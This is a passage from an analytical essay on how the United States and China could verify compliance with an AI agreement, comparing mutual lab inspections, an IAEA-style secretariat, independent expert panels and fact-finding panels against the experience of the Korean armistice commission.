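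*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a channel between the two countries alone, because fewer parties are easier to coordinate and bring fewer competing political agendas. This is sound advice for a warning system, where speed matters and nobody has to prove anything, but it is less persuasive for an accusation, because the accuser usually wants third parties to believe it.

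### American and Chinese inspectors in each other's companies

Choussat and Khoja, of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, propose inspections without neutrals. Under their "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read, but not change, the companies' internal messages, code, work logs and records of chip use. They could also question employees and use AI agents to search the logs for anything suspicious. The companies already record most of this information for their own purposes, so the inspectors would not have to wait for new technology.

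This would repair the worst parts of the Korean design. Nobody would vote on whether to send a team, because the team would already be there. The inspectors also would not depend on what the host chose to announce, as they had at Manpo, because with a company's full chip records they could look for work that the company had not mentioned.

Choussat and Khoja give two answers to the problem of secrets. They argue that AI companies already leak badly, through staff who change jobs, published research, bribery and hacking, so inspection would change little. They also note that Americans and Russians used to inspect each other's bases and count warheads. The first argument has some force, but a rival gains less from a spy who steals part of a method than from an inspector allowed to read all of it. The second is weaker, because an inspector can count warheads without learning how to build them,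 whereas a work log may describe exactly how to build the model.

They expect that auditing the chip makers, together with satellite pictures and electricity records, would expose any large project hidden elsewhere. If one government refused access or later withdrew it, the other government could fall back on export controls, sabotage of suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. But an agreement is meant to make such attacks unnecessary, so this fallback is a poor answer to denied access. Mutual inspection would also leave no one to judge between the two governments when their inspectors disagreed.

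### A permanent secretariat

An international agency with its own staff could act without waiting for two delegations to agree. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. He thinks this is manageable because rules on the largest models can focus on five to ten companies, and because many chipmaking steps each involve only one to three companies.

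His agency could also bar countries that did not comply with its safeguards from importing the most advanced chips. This would be a much stronger threat against Brazil or the UAE than against the two rivals, since the United States controls much of the supply and China is building its own. Belfield also suggests that the agency could grow out of an existing network of government AI safety institutes, whose members in 2024 were the United States, several of its allies, Singapore and the European Union's AI Office. If China joined later, it would have to accept inspectors trained by countries friendly to the United States, under rules those countries had written.

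The draft by Scher and colleagues also has a professional body, led by a Director-General who could change the limits on computing immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days. That would help with a dispute like the one over aircraft "of the same type", where nobody had the authority to update an outdated rule. But the United States and China could each veto the body's actions, and a Director-General would need both governments' approval for a second four-year term.

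The draft most resembles the Korean arrangement in its rule on surprise inspections. Once the council has approved an inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours, and officials can search vehicles leaving in the meantime. These are much better terms than the team at Uiju had. However, the council can approve an inspection only by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto a search of its own data centres. The nuclear test-ban treaty avoids this problem by requiring 30 votes out of 51. A council of two cannot copy that rule, but the draft could let the Director-General order an inspection alone, or let either power order a few each year without the other's consent. The draft already limits inspections to 20 a year in any one country, so the second option would not expose the host to an unlimited number.

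A secretariat would therefore fix the Korean commission's slowness and its dependence on the two armies for drivers and interpreters, but the veto would remain unless the two governments gave it up.

### Experts instead of states

The two governments could choose people instead of countries. A Brazilian computer scientist serving as an individual would not need instructions from her government, and China could accept her without accepting Brazil's foreign policy. This would have helped in Korea, where the Polish and Czechoslovak members had to wait for orders before voting. There are also many more suitable people than suitable countries. Even Singapore or India might supply someone both sides trusted.

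Researchers from the rival countries can work together on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, sorts the ways of checking claims about AI into three kinds, based on oversight, mathematical proof and infrastructure. It also discusses how the two countries could develop the necessary tools in a way that both trusted. But agreeing on methods is easier than agreeing that one's own government has cheated, and Chinese and American panel members would have to consider the risk to their families at home.

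Experts from third countries would be safer, but their careers could still expose them to pressure. A scientist may depend on an American company for computing time or on a Chinese university for students, and she has less protection than a state if either government turns against her. The agreement could give members long, well-paid, non-renewable terms and bar them from working for any AI company for some years afterwards. Khrushchev would have said that these rules could not make anyone neutral, but they would make members harder to buy, and the main danger in the arithmetic above was a single bought member.

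Individual experts would have no more power than states to enter a building, and probably less, because a government can refuse a scientist without offending another government.

### A panel that only finds facts

Finally, the panel could report facts without giving a verdict. In the case of the 10,000 chips, it might report that the hall contained 10,012 chips on the day of the visit, that power readings showed heavy use for the previous 100 days, and that the company had supplied network records for 2,000 chips and refused them for the rest. Each government would then decide whether this was a violation.

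This would make the members' nationality less important wherever others could repeat the work. Tests that anyone can rerun and records that show any tampering would help. Dong argues for both in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua University in Beijing. If a Swiss and an Indian team reran the same part of a training run and got the same result, a critic would have to find fault with the calculation rather than with either team's nationality.

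Fact-finding alone would not prevent a split, as the prisoner-camp inquiry in Korea showed. The panel's report would have to separate agreed facts from disputed ones, as the two armies' own observer teams did inside the demilitarized zone. No member should be able to delay publication by refusing to sign. If the team at Uiju had worked this way, it could have reported within days what it saw and what the commander refused to show it.

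The two governments could still interpret such a report as they liked. Washington would probably call the missing network records proof of guilt, and Beijing would say they were trade secrets. But they would be arguing about 8,000 specific chips, and Japan or Brazil could ask China why it would not show the records to a panel that had promised to keep them secret.
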